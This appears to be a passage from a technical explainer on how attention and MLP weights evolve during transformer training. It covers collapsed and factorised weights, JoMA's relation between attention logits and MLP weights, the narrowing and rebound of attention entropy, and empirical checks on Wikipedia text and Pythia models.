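The simulation solves the theory's own equations, so it illustrates the theory without testing it. In tests on trained models, using both synthetic data and datasets where people had marked the relevant words, faster attention learning put more attention on relevant tokens, with predictions about as accurate as before. Vashisht and Ramaswamy note that, besides learning rates, an imbalance at initialisation or weight decay (which shrinks weights during training) might also change how much each of the two layers contributes, but they leave these possibilities to future work.

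### Collapsed and factorised weights

Theorem 1 treats each layer as a single matrix, which Vashisht and Ramaswamy call a collapsed parameterisation. An ordinary transformer uses a factorised one, in which each layer is a product of matrices. The two can represent the same functions if the factors are large enough, but gradient descent moves them at different speeds.

A single number is enough to see why. Suppose that a weight *c* is the product of two equal positive factors, and that *g* is the push that a collapsed weight would receive at a learning rate of one. Each factor receives the push *g* multiplied by the other factor. By the product rule,

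$$\dot c = 2c\,g.$$

The factorised weight behaves like a collapsed weight whose learning rate is 2*c*, so it learns more slowly than the collapsed weight while *c* is below one half and faster afterwards. Starting from 0.01 under a constant push of 1, the collapsed weight takes about 0.5 units of time to reach 0.5, and the factorised one takes about 2. To reach 10, the collapsed weight takes about 10 units and the factorised one about 3.5.

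Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove the matrix version in their Lemma 2. Doubling a factorised matrix doubles its effective learning rate, so factorising acts like a learning rate that rises as the weights grow. The lemma requires the two factors to start balanced, which means roughly that neither is larger than the other. Gradient descent with very small steps then keeps them balanced. The factors cannot both start at zero, as the matrices in Theorem 1 do, because each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor and neither would ever change.

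A matrix can also grow at different speeds in different directions. Growth is faster in directions where the product is already strong, which favours solutions built from a few strong directions. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) shows a similar effect in attention without a trained output layer. Training the query and key matrices separately favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's strengths in its separate directions. Training their product directly favours a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which does not encourage a small number of directions.

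*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian analysis, finds that replacing the product with one matrix is harmless when the key vectors have many more dimensions than the embeddings. In a standard transformer with several heads, the keys have fewer dimensions than the embeddings, so this result does not apply. A learning rate that rises with the weights is therefore a good description of how fast a factorised layer grows, but it leaves out part of what the layer learns.

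### When the benefit of sharper attention disappears

In the fixed-attention experiment, the benefit of narrowing faded once distinct tokens had about 40% of the attention. Below that share, more attention helped for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. That experiment used a factorised output layer. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also ran it with a collapsed output layer. The loss then fell more slowly when the share was between 20% and 80%, so more attention continued to help over a much wider range. The slower output layer left more error, which could keep sharpening attention.

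The 40% figure is specific to this dataset and training schedule. Because the distinct tokens identify the class, the output layer can eventually bring the loss close to zero even with a small fixed share of attention on them. The benefit must therefore fade for a collapsed layer too, but later. Still, the experiment fits the training runs, where models with a collapsed output layer attended mostly to distinct tokens and the fully factorised model made many correct predictions with little attention on them.

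The idea goes back to *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, in which Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) studied models with one part that selects a segment of the input and another that classifies it. The selecting part improved quickly at first and faltered later with soft attention, which mixes the segments by weight as a transformer does, but improved slowly at first and faster later with hard attention, which commits to one segment. They traced the difference to how the classifier learns while the selection stays fixed, and proposed a hybrid of the two methods.

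### Where larger output weights cannot compensate

In the orthogonal data, every sequence has the same proportion of distinct tokens, so diffuse attention weakens the evidence by the same factor in each one. A single set of larger output weights can then compensate across all sequences, but not if the proportion varies enough between them.

The task in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* is an extreme case, because the model has to detect a symbol in a sequence of any length. Under uniform attention, a single occurrence gets half the attention in a sequence of two symbols but only a twentieth in a sequence of twenty. The model's output is the attention-weighted sum of the output weights, minus one, and the correct output is one in both cases. If only the target symbol has a nonzero output weight, that weight would have to be 4 for the short sequence and 40 for the long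 one.

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the other symbols' weights cannot fix this. However the attention is fixed beforehand, no output weights bring the loss close to zero for some target symbol. Training attention alone also fails for some target if the output weights are fixed beforehand. Extra heads with fixed attention help only in large numbers. For an alphabet of *d* symbols, *d* heads are enough, because each can attend to a different symbol. Any number up to a small multiple of √*d* is too few, at least while the output weights stay below a certain size.

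Next-token prediction tolerates more variation in the output, because cross-entropy only requires the correct token to have a large enough lead, whereas the squared loss in this task penalises outputs that are too high as well as too low. But the proportion of useful tokens also varies in real text, so larger output weights probably compensate less fully for diffuse attention there than in the orthogonal data.

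### Where the two theories agree and differ

Both theories predict that a higher learning-rate ratio makes attention sharper at the same loss, because in both the total push on attention is proportional to the ratio times the square of the output scale. That product appears in Tian and colleagues' Γ and on the right-hand side of the solution to Vashisht and Ramaswamy's equations. In both theories, the attention logits change in proportion to this product early in training, while attention has moved little.

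The theories make different predictions once common tokens start to run out of attention. In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's model, the push relative to the output layer's progress is proportional to the common tokens' remaining share of attention, 1 − *a*. In Tian and colleagues' model, L2 normalisation makes it fall with the fourth power of the common token's weight. Halving the common tokens' attention therefore roughly halves the push in the first model and divides it by sixteen in the second.

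Late in training, at the same output scale, a hundredfold increase in the learning-rate ratio therefore divides the common tokens' share by about 100 in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's model, but divides the common token's weight by only about three in Tian and colleagues' model.

The growth laws ln² *t* and ln ln *t* exaggerate the difference between the two models, because Lemma 3 covers only the period before common tokens have lost their attention. After that, growth in both models follows the slower law, though with different constants.

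"Sharper" also means different things in the two papers. Vashisht and Ramaswamy track the total share of attention on distinct tokens, which they treat as interchangeable. The Syn-Medium tests measure how unevenly attention is spread among the distinct tokens. A model that divides all its attention equally among ten distinct tokens has a total share of 100%, but also the highest possible entropy over those tokens, about 2.3. The entropy threshold in Syn-Medium therefore doesn't contradict the newer theory, which predicts that the total share keeps rising with the ratio but doesn't predict which distinct token gets the most attention.

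The experiments test the direction of the effect but not its size. One would need to train the same model to the same output scale at many ratios, with and without L2 normalisation, to find out whether the common tokens' share falls in inverse proportion to the ratio or only to its fourth root.

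## Adding an MLP: attention scores recovered from MLP weights

Vashisht and Ramaswamy's equations link the growth of attention to the square of the output scale. In October 2023, Tian and colleagues had already derived a relation of this kind for each token separately, for a model with an MLP and a residual connection. In the simplest version of their framework, JoMA (joint dynamics of MLP and attention), a token's attention logit equals half the sum of the squared MLP weights on that token. One can therefore track the MLP weights alone and calculate the attention from them.

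### The two missing parts

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, has two layers of weights with a nonlinear activation function between them. Each node in the lower layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the results and applies the activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The upper layer then combines the nodes' outputs.

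The solution for the output table in *Scan and Snap* relies on a linear output layer, so it would not apply to an MLP.

A residual connection would have undermined a different assumption, that classes overlap weakly. In the working example, adding the embedding of "the" to both mixtures and rescaling them to length one would raise their overlap from 4/9 to 13/18, above the limit of 1/2. In their first paper, Tian and colleagues sketch how classes with the same query token would then affect each other much more strongly than classes with different query tokens.

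### What the new model contains

In JoMA, the MLP receives the attended mixture plus the query token's embedding. Write $b_l$ for the attention on contextual token *l*, and $v_{kl}$ for the weight of node *k* on that token. The node's output is

$$h_k = \phi\Big(\sum_l v_{kl}\,b_l + w_k\cdot u_m\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, $w_k$ is the node's full list of weights and $u_m$ is the embedding of the query token. The last term is the same for every sequence that ends in "the". The residual connection therefore works like an adjustable threshold for each query token, and the node still needs attention to tell "cat sat on the" from "dog sat on the".

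The attention logits are still free parameters, as in the first model, but the analysis no longer requires the output layer to learn much faster than attention. It also drops the L2 normalisation, which was one of the causes of the extreme slowdown in the first model.

The rest of the network appears in the analysis only through a signal $g_k$, which measures how much a small increase in the node's output would improve the prediction. Tian and colleagues assume that averages involving this signal stay constant during training. The basic relation between attention and MLP weights doesn't need this assumption, but the later results do.

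The embeddings, including those of the query and contextual tokens, must have length one and be orthogonal to each other. The evidence for this is less direct than it appears, because Tian and colleagues measured similarities in trained models between the output vectors of MLP nodes, which serve as tokens for the next layer, and not between word embeddings.

### Deriving the relation

The simplest case is what Tian and colleagues call exponential attention. It is softmax attention with a fixed constant *A* in place of the sum that makes the weights add up to one:

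$$b_l = \frac{x_l\,e^{z_l}}{A}.$$

Here $x_l$ is the token's frequency in the sequence and $z_l$ is its attention logit. All training sequences end in the same query token, so we can leave out the index *m*.

Gradient descent changes an MLP weight in proportion to the signal, the slope of the activation function and the input that the weight multiplies:

$$\dot v_{kl} = \mathbb{E}\big[g_k\,\phi'_k\,b_l\big].$$

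The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training sequences. An attention logit influences the prediction through $b_l$. Because the exponential function is its own derivative, raising $z_l$ by a small amount ε raises $b_l$ by ε$b_l$, and this changes the input of node *k* by ε$b_l v_{kl}$. Adding up the effects on all nodes gives

$$\dot z_l = \sum_k v_{kl}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_k\,\phi'_k\,b_l\big].$$

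The average in this equation is the same one that moves the MLP weight, so we can replace it with $\dot v_{kl}$:

$$\dot z_l = \sum_k v_{kl}\,\dot v_{kl} = \frac{d}{dt}\Big(\frac12\sum_k v_{kl}^2\Big).$$

The logit and half the sum of squares change at the same rate. If both start at zero, they stay equal:

$$z_l = \frac12\sum_k v_{kl}^2.$$

If two nodes have weights of 2 and −1 on "cat" and the others have none, the logit of "cat" is 2.5, which multiplies its unnormalised attention by about 12. The signs of the weights make no difference, so a word that counts against "mat" gets as much attention as one that counts equally strongly for it.

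A symmetry explains why the relation is so simple. If we raise the logit of "cat" by *s* and divide every node's weight on "cat" by $e^s$, the model's output does not change. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it. This is true for any activation function and any loss.

The derivation uses the same learning rate for both sets of weights. If the rates differ, their ratio *r* multiplies the sum of squares, as it does in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's equations.

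Tian and colleagues also cover linear attention, where $b_l = x_l z_l/A$. The same steps give

$$z_l^2 = \sum_k v_{kl}^2 + c,$$

with a constant *c* that depends on the starting values. They set *c* to zero for a model that starts at zero, but such a model would never learn to use its context. With zero logits no contextual token reaches the MLP, and with zero MLP weights no signal reaches the logits. Linear attention therefore needs a nonzero start.

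### Softmax attention

In ordinary softmax attention, raising the logit of "cat" also takes attention away from every other token. This adds a second term to the equation for the logit:

$$\dot z_l = \sum_k v_{kl}\,\dot v_{kl} - \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[g_k\,\phi'_k\,b_l\,(b\cdot v_k)\big].$$

To integrate it, Tian and colleagues make two further assumptions. They replace the factor $b_l$ in the second term with its average over sequences, $\bar b_l$, which is legitimate if attention does not vary together with the rest of that term. They also take this average to be constant during training. The result is

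$$z_l = \frac12\sum_k\big(v_{kl}^2 - \lVert v_k\rVert^2\,\bar b_l\big) + c_l,$$

where $\lVert v_k\rVert^2$ is the sum of the node's squared weights on all contextual tokens. The minus sign keeps the logits adding up to zero when they start at zero, as softmax requires, because the average attention weights add up to one.

Both assumptions are hard to defend in general. In the working example, the sequences that put attention on *a*₁ are exactly those where "mat" is correct, so attention and the signal vary together. The second assumption treats average attention as constant in a formula meant to describe how attention changes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the formula is useful.

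Tian and colleagues tested the formula by training models with softmax attention and a linear activation function, then comparing the formula's logits with the real ones. In one dataset, token frequencies changed smoothly from one class to the next, and in the other they were random. The correlation was high in both cases, though the text gives no figure. Neither half of the formula tracked the logits by itself, so the subtracted term is necessary. But a high correlation is weak evidence about scale, because it would be just as high if the formula doubled every logit. The test therefore gives better evidence that the formula predicts which tokens get more attention than that it predicts how sharply attention is concentrated.

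### Several query tokens and real training steps

The restriction to one query token is more serious than it looks. "The" and "his" have separate rows of attention logits but share the same MLP weights. If training includes both, each changes the MLP's weights on "cat". Repeating the derivation for exponential attention with several query tokens gives

$$\sum_m z_{ml} = \frac12\sum_k v_{kl}^2,$$

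again starting from zero. The MLP weights then determine only the total of a token's logits over all query tokens. They can't show whether "the" or "his" attends more to "cat".

Real training also moves in discrete steps. If a step changes an MLP weight *v* by δ, then *v*²/2 changes by *v*δ + δ²/2, but the logit changes by only *v*δ. The difference, δ²/2, is small when the steps are small, but it accumulates.

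Researchers have since studied such conserved quantities more generally. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that adding a skip connection to a block leaves its conservation laws unchanged. JoMA shows this directly, since the query token's embedding is orthogonal to the contextual ones and drops out of the equation for $v_{kl}$. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) reports that in experiments on images and text, conserved quantities stayed within bounds under discrete training steps.

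Ordinary training practices may still disturb these laws. For a test on a small character-level language model, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) describes turning off dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network) and gradient clipping (capping the size of updates) to avoid interference. The test covers quantities that relate query weights to key weights and value weights to output weights, but not JoMA's link between attention and the MLP.

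### The driving force of a token

With a linear activation function, the slope $\phi'$ is always one. The push on a token's MLP weight then depends on a fixed property of the data, multiplied by the learned attention factor $e^{z_l}$. We can call this property the driving force:

$$\Delta_l = \mathbb{E}[g\,x_l] = \mathbb{E}_l[g]\;P(l|m).$$

The first factor, $\mathbb{E}_l[g]$, is the average signal over the token's occurrences and measures its discriminating power. The second is the token's frequency in sequences that end in the query token.

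In the working example, suppose a single node scores "mat" against "rug" and at first gives each a probability of one half. The signal is then +½ in sequences where "mat" is correct and −½ where "rug" is correct.

| Contextual token | Frequency over both classes | Average signal | Driving force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*₁ | 0.2 | +½ | +0.10 |
| *b*₁ | 0.1 | +½ | +0.05 |
| *a*₂ | 0.2 | −½ | −0.10 |
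| *b*₂ | 0.1 | −½ | −0.05 |

The common token *s* has no driving force because its positive and negative signals cancel. Tian and colleagues define the signal for a one-layer model more loosely, as one when the node's token is correct and zero otherwise. Taken literally, this would give *s* as much driving force as *a*₁, so the signal has to include the negative part.

*Scan and Snap* divided tokens into two categories, whereas the driving force places them on a scale. A word that occurs a thousand times before "mat" and once before "rug" has an average signal of 0.499, almost the same as a perfectly distinct token. A word that precedes "mat" three times out of four has an average signal of ¼, so it would have to occur twice as often as a distinct token to have the same driving force.

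Each query token also has its own scale, so a word no longer counts as common just because it goes with different answers under different query tokens.

### Linear activation leads to winner-takes-all

For a single node with exponential attention, we can substitute $z_l = v_l^2/2$ into the equation for the MLP weight. With *A* set to one, it becomes

$$\dot v_l = \Delta_l\,e^{v_l^2/2}.$$

Growth feeds on itself: a larger weight means a larger logit, which brings more attention, and this makes the weight grow faster. Moving the exponential to the left and integrating from zero gives

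$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{v_l}{\sqrt2}\Big) = \Delta_l\,t.$$

The error function, erf, rises from zero towards one as its argument goes from zero to infinity. Since *t* is the same for all tokens, $\operatorname{erf}(v_l/\sqrt2)/\Delta_l$ must be the same for all of them. This is Theorem 2 of *JoMA*, except that the paper has erf(*v*/2). This appears to be a slip, because differentiating erf(*v*/2) gives $e^{-v^2/4}$ instead of the required $e^{-v^2/2}$, and a later proof in the paper evaluates the same integral with √2.

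The token with the largest driving force, positive or negative, reaches the limit of the error function first. Its weight goes to infinity at a finite time, about 1.25/|Δ|, while the other weights are still finite. A token with half that driving force stops where erf(*v*/√2) = ½, at a weight of about 0.67 (the printed formula would give 0.95). Its logit is then 0.23, so its attention before normalisation has grown by about 26%.

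In the working example, *b*₁ has half the driving force of *a*₁. Their weights develop as follows.

| Share of the time to divergence | Weight on *a*₁ | Weight on *b*₁ | Attention on *a*₁ relative to *b*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.60 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 0.67 | 44 |
| 99.99% | 3.89 | 0.67 | 3,100 |

At the same time, the weight on *a*₂ diverges in the negative direction. But *a*₁ and *a*₂ never occur in the same sequence, so each receives all the attention in its own class.

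In *Scan and Snap*, the logit of the common token *s* falls, but with exponential attention it stays at zero. Each logit is then a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and *s* loses attention only because the logits of other tokens grow.

Tian and colleagues extend the theorem to softmax attention if the normalising sum is the same for all sequences and the average attention is equal for all tokens. The second condition is hard to reconcile with one token dominating. However, they show that in a trained softmax model with a linear activation function, some weights kept growing while the rest levelled off after an initial rise. A fading signal alone would slow all the weights, so this difference between tokens is some evidence that the theorem applies beyond its strict conditions.

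### Narrowing without freezing

Tian and colleagues write that JoMA coincides with *Scan and Snap* when the activation function is linear. Attention narrows in both analyses, but in *Scan and Snap* the narrowing slows until attention looks frozen, while in JoMA's linear case with exponential attention it accelerates until a weight becomes infinite.

The difference comes mainly from the assumption of a constant signal. With cross-entropy, the signal should fade as the prediction error shrinks. Holding it constant amounts to maximising the average of $g_k h_k$ with $g_k$ fixed. A linear node can improve this objective forever by making its output larger, so the push on attention continues however good the predictions become.

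Tian and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that it holds when only one layer is trained, and holds approximately in joint training because weights change gradually. The first claim seems too strong, because even if every layer above is fixed, a change in this layer's output changes the prediction and therefore the backpropagated error. Gradual change does not justify the second claim either, because small changes can add up to a large one over a training run.

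To restore the fading signal in the working example, we turn the node's output *h* into a probability for "mat" of $1/(1+e^{-h})$. The two classes mirror each other, so the error shrinks by the same factor for every token. The relation between the weights in Theorem 2 therefore still holds, and only the pace changes. When the correct answer has a probability of 99.9%, *a*₁ gets about 13 times as much attention as *b*₁. At 99.9999%, the error is a thousand times smaller, but the ratio is only about 24. After that, the logit of *a*₁ grows roughly as ln ln *t*, the same slow pace as in *Scan and Snap*.

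## Nonlinear MLPs: attention narrows and then widens

JoMA's winner-takes-all result depends on a linear activation function. For a nonlinear one such as ReLU, Tian and colleagues predict that attention first narrows onto the tokens that occur most often with the query token, then widens to include less frequent ones. In this analysis, each MLP weight moves toward a finite target instead of growing forever, and the weights for the strongest tokens reach their targets before those for weaker tokens.

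The argument relies on several simplifications, and when all of them hold, the widening is far too small to see. Small models trained on Wikipedia text showed the predicted curve, but the evidence from larger models is weaker.

### How a nonlinear node selects what it learns from

Each training sequence changes a node's weights in proportion to the slope of the activation function. With a linear function, every sequence contributes. ReLU has a slope of one when the node's weighted sum is positive and zero when it is negative, so sequences that give a negative sum don't change the node's weights. The weights determine which sequences these are, so a token's driving force changes during training.

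Theorem 3 of *JoMA* describes this for uniform attention. It assumes that sequences fall into clusters. Cluster *c* has a list of average token frequencies, $\bar x_c$, its sequences scatter around that average equally in all directions, and the signal is the same for all of them. The node's weights on the contextual tokens, written together as *v*, then change as

$$\dot v = \frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert}\sum_c a_c\,\theta_1(r_c)\,\bar x_c + \frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert^3}\sum_c a_c\,\theta_2(r_c)\,v.$$

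Here $a_c$ is the cluster's signal times its share of the data, and $r_c$ measures how strongly the cluster's average sequence activates the node, including the threshold that comes from the query token. The function $\theta_1$ is a gate. For ReLU, it rises from zero, when the cluster leaves the node off, to one, when the whole cluster switches it on. Each cluster pulls the weights towards its own token frequencies, but only to the extent that the node already responds to it. The second term changes the length of *v* but not its direction.

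Tian and colleagues revised this theorem for the conference version of March 2024, but the factors of 1/‖*v*‖ still look like a mistake. The accompanying lemma gives the share of a cluster that activates a ReLU node as $\theta_1/\lVert v\rVert$, which could exceed one when the weights are small. The factors make no difference in the next step, where *v* has length one.

### Where the finite target comes from

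The full equation is hard to solve, so Tian and colleagues keep *v* at length one and suppose that it already points nearly towards one cluster, with the other clusters leaving the node switched off. Let $\mu$ be that cluster's list of average frequencies, rescaled to length one. Near $\mu$, the push on the weights is roughly $\mu - v$. To bring attention back in, they multiply each token's push by its learned attention factor, which the JoMA relation gives as $e^{v_l^2/2}$ for a single node with exponential attention. The result is their Equation 7:

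$$\dot v_l \propto (\mu_l - v_l)\,e^{v_l^2/2}.$$

In the linear case, the bracket was a constant $\Delta_l$, and the growing exponential drove the largest weight to infinity. In the nonlinear case, the bracket shrinks to zero as the weight approaches $\mu_l$, so the exponential changes how fast the weight converges but not its limit.

The target is finite mainly because the node's weight vector has a fixed length, rather than because of the activation function. A linear node held at length one would also stop changing once it pointed in the direction of its driving forces. A ReLU node whose length can change may never stop, because doubling all its weights, including those that set its threshold, doubles its output. If the signal for each sequence stays constant, as the analysis assumes, and attention stays uniform, a node whose output helps on average keeps getting longer.

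In an appendix they label tentative, Tian and colleagues find points where the weights of a free ReLU node stop changing, in a case with one helpful and one harmful cluster. These points require a particular balance between the two clusters, so that the node's benefit and harm cancel exactly. In a real model, weight decay or the shrinking prediction error could stop the weights from growing, but not necessarily at $\mu$.

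Equation 7 also changes which tokens count as strong. In the linear case, the common token *s* in the working example had no driving force. In Equation 7, the target $\mu$ contains only frequencies within one cluster, so it doesn't reflect how well a token distinguishes that cluster from the others. If each class in the example forms a cluster, the targets for class 1 are 2/3 for *s*, 2/3 for *a*₁ and 1/3 for *b*₁, so the uninformative *s* is as strong as the best distinct token.

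### Fast tokens and slow tokens

Theorem 4 compares how quickly two weights approach their targets. Let $\delta_l = 1 - v_l/\mu_l$ be the fraction of the distance that token *l* still has to cover. When the weight is close to its target, the exponential factor is almost constant at $e^{\mu_l^2/2}$, so the remaining distance shrinks exponentially at that rate. For two tokens *j* and *k*, this gives

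$$\frac{\ln\big(\delta_j(0)/\delta_j(t)\big)}{\ln\big(\delta_k(0)/\delta_k(t)\big)} \approx e^{(\mu_j^2-\mu_k^2)/2}.$$

The token with the larger target converges faster. The theorem includes an error term that becomes negligible only very late. For weights that start at zero, the proof's bound guarantees the formula only when the slower token has much less than a thousandth of the distance to its target left to cover. The weights converge in the same order before then, but one has to solve Equation 7 to see by how much.

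Attention entropy falls and then partly recovers because the weights for frequent tokens grow faster than those for rarer ones. All weights start small, so the learned factors are nearly equal and entropy is high. The weights for frequent tokens then approach their targets first, which widens the gap between the attention logits of frequent and rarer tokens and lowers the entropy. Once these weights stop growing, those for rarer tokens continue to grow, so the gap narrows and entropy rises. It stays below its starting value because the targets are unequal.

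The same order of learning should appear in the MLP. Tian and colleagues predict that the rank of its lower weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, falls while a few strong components dominate and rises again when the others catch up.

### The size of the effect

If $\mu$ has length one, its squared components add up to one, so the exponent in Theorem 4 is at most one half. No token can therefore converge more than $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ times as fast as another. In the working example, which has three targets, *a*₁ converges only 1.18 times as fast as *b*₁.

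A head start that small barely affects attention. In an example with two tokens, one is twice as frequent as the other, their targets are 0.894 and 0.447, and both weights start at zero. When the stronger token's weight has covered 90% of the distance to its target, the weaker token's weight has covered 87%. The entropy of the learned attention factors falls from 0.693 to 0.682, then rises by about 0.00001.

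The narrowing is also tiny. *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a study of attention in language model pretraining, proves a minimum logit gap for sharp attention. For one of ten tokens to receive 90% of the attention, its logit must exceed the lowest one by at least 4.4, but a single node with a target of length one can produce a gap of at most 0.5.

The proof of Theorem 4 works for positive targets of any length, and the results are very different for longer targets. Solving Equation 7 for the same two tokens with the targets scaled up gives the following values.

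| Length of the target | Final speed ratio | Weaker token's progress when the stronger is at 90% | Lowest entropy | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 87% | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 75% | 0.528 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 15 | 57% | 0.163 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 120 | 41% | 0.016 | 0.047 |

The recovery is barely noticeable at length 2 and obvious at length 3. Tian and colleagues illustrate their prediction by simulating Equation 7, and entropy drops and then recovers, but they do not state the target's length. They also compute entropy from $v^2$, although their own relation uses $v^2/2$. This exaggerates the recovery, but at length 1 it would still be only about 0.00003 for these two tokens, so the simulation presumably used a longer target than the derivation allows.

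The effective target could be longer if several nodes learned the same pattern. Every node adds to the attention logit, so *K* identical nodes multiply the exponent by *K*, and the cap on the speed ratio rises from $e^{1/2}$ to $e^{K/2}$. This is equivalent to a single node with a target of length √*K*. The last three rows of the table also describe 4, 9 and 16 identical nodes, which are small numbers for an MLP with thousands of nodes. But the derivation treats one node at a time, and nothing in it makes nodes share a pattern.

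So Equation 7 can produce a visible rebound, though not at the scale at which Tian and colleagues derive it.

### A proposed benefit in deep models

Tian and colleagues see no clear benefit in learning weak tokens late in a one-layer model, and say it may only slow training. They expect it to help in deep models, where a lower layer can leave weak associations for higher layers to learn.

To make this precise, they assume that a tree of hidden yes-or-no variables generates the text. The class label is at the top, and each variable passes its value down to its children with some chance of error. The variables at the bottom are tokens, and a yes means the token appears in the sequence. In a recipe, for example, "salt" and "pepper" might share a close ancestor that stands for seasoning, while "salt" and "oven" share only a distant one that stands for cooking.

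A parameter ρ sets how reliable the copying is: a child has its parent's value with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Theorem 5 gives the probability that token *l* appears when token *m* does. If *L* is the depth of the tree, *H* the number of levels up to their closest shared ancestor, and ρ₀ a similar parameter for the class label, then

$$P(l|m) = 1 - \frac{1-\rho^{2H}}{2\,(1-\rho_0\,\rho^{L-1})}.$$

When ρ and ρ₀ are equal and very close to one, this simplifies to about 1 − *H*/*L*. In a tree of depth four, a token then appears with its nearest relatives about 75% of the time, and with tokens whose shared ancestor is three levels up about 25% of the time.

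This limit describes words that are rare but strongly clustered. With ρ = 0.99, each token appears in about 2% of sequences overall. The contrast shrinks if copying is less reliable. With ρ = 0.8, each token appears in about 30% of sequences, and the two conditional probabilities are about 70% and 38%.

The argument from here is qualitative. Suppose the query token is "salt". Attention in the lowest layer picks up "pepper" first because the two co-occur most, and an MLP node learns to detect the pair. That node represents "seasoning" and serves as a token for the next layer. Another node might combine "oven" and "bake" into "baking" in the same way. "Seasoning" and "baking" are closely related, so the next layer links them quickly. The direct link between "salt" and "oven" develops slowly in the lowest layer, so the higher layer has time to account for their co-occurrence.

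No theorem covers this interaction between layers. The explanation also depends on how much more slowly the weak links are learned. If the only two tokens are a near relative with a conditional frequency of 75% and a distant relative with 25%, then with a target of length one, the near relative converges only about 1.5 times as fast. It is unclear whether such a short delay would give a higher layer enough time to learn the distant link first. The benefit also comes from the early narrowing, which keeps distant tokens out of the lowest layer's attention. When attention widens later, the lowest layer could still learn the distant link itself, unless a higher layer has already accounted for it.

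### Do hidden nodes learn the tree?

The explanation depends on MLP nodes coming to represent the tree's hidden variables, and Tian and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They generated sequences of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, using three-layer trees, and trained three-layer transformers on them with the Adam optimiser. They knew the hidden variables but did not give them to the model. For each variable, they found the MLP node in the corresponding layer whose activity correlated most strongly with it, and they averaged the results over five random seeds.

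Nodes recovered the lowest level of the tree almost perfectly, with an average correlation between 0.94 and 1.00 in the lowest layer. They recovered the next level only partly, with an average correlation between about 0.55 and 0.81 in the layer above, which tended to be lower for more complicated trees.

Picking the best match among many nodes raises the correlation even if the nodes have learned nothing, and Tian and colleagues do not report the correlation for an untrained network. Chance matches are unlikely to explain values near one, but they could account for some of the correlation in the second layer. The test compares nodes with variables only after training, so it supports the assumption that nodes can represent hidden variables but does not test whether near relatives combine first or whether attention controls the order.

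In real language models, one node can respond to several unrelated patterns. Tian and colleagues give examples from Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, such as a neuron that activates on both "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics". JoMA allows for this because patterns belonging to different query tokens can occupy separate directions in a node's weights. So a node in a trained model doesn't necessarily represent a single variable in a tree.

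### Entropy curves on Wikipedia text

Tian and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on WikiText2 and WikiText103 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and tracked attention entropy, which rises as attention widens. In one-layer models, entropy fell and then recovered, much as in their simulation. In deeper models, the top layers followed a similar curve, but the recovery was suppressed in the bottom layers.

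They attribute this difference to the layers above taking over the weaker associations, which fits the tree explanation. But it is difficult to test the theory with entropy curves alone, because it can account for a missing rebound by citing an interaction between layers. Training the same bottom layer with and without the layers above it, on data from a known tree, would be more informative.

At large learning rates, attention became extremely sparse, as in *Scan and Snap*. The curve that fell and recovered came with the lowest validation loss, which is the loss on text held out from training. The rebound therefore looks like a sign of healthy training, but the learning rate affects every part of the model, so a suitable rate could produce both the lower loss and the wider attention without one causing the other.

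Equation 7 also cannot explain why large learning rates led to sparser attention. In continuous time, a higher learning rate for the whole model only moves it along the same path faster, so entropy should fall and recover sooner. If entropy stays low, the cause must be something the equation leaves out, such as the size of the discrete steps.

### Evidence from larger models

Tian and colleagues measured attention on WikiText103 in OPT-2.7B and three sizes of Pythia (70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), using publicly released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The fall and recovery of attention entropy was weaker than in their own small models. The pattern was much clearer in the stable rank of the MLP's lower matrix, which is the sum of the squared strengths in its separate directions divided by the largest of those squares. Stable rank fell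 and recovered in the top layers but only fell in the bottom ones. BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, behaved similarly.

They suggest that stable rank may be more reliable than attention entropy because it depends only on the model's weights, whereas entropy also depends on the text. That is a reasonable argument for measuring rank, but rank is still not a measure of attention. Only the JoMA relation links the two, and it may not hold in these models if rank rebounds clearly while attention entropy hardly does.

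*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) follows five versions of Pythia-410M and describes a representation space that compresses quickly at the start of training, expands, and then compresses significantly later. The first two phases resemble the fall and recovery of rank that JoMA predicts, but JoMA has no counterpart to the second compression.

Later measurements mostly show attention narrowing, with no general widening afterwards. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports that attention entropy fell across the layers of a 575-million-parameter LLaMA-type model early in training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measures attention entropy at the point in a sentence where a model has to apply a grammatical rule. This entropy often fell or levelled off after the model had begun to generalise the rule.

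Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison with JoMA's experiments in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*. They trained character-level models with four to eight layers and nonlinear MLPs on WikiText-103, using the same learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Attention became more peaked, and by the end of training the middle layers gave an average of 51% of their attention to a single position. However, they summarise each run mainly by the slope of a fitted line, which could hide a small widening of attention towards the end.

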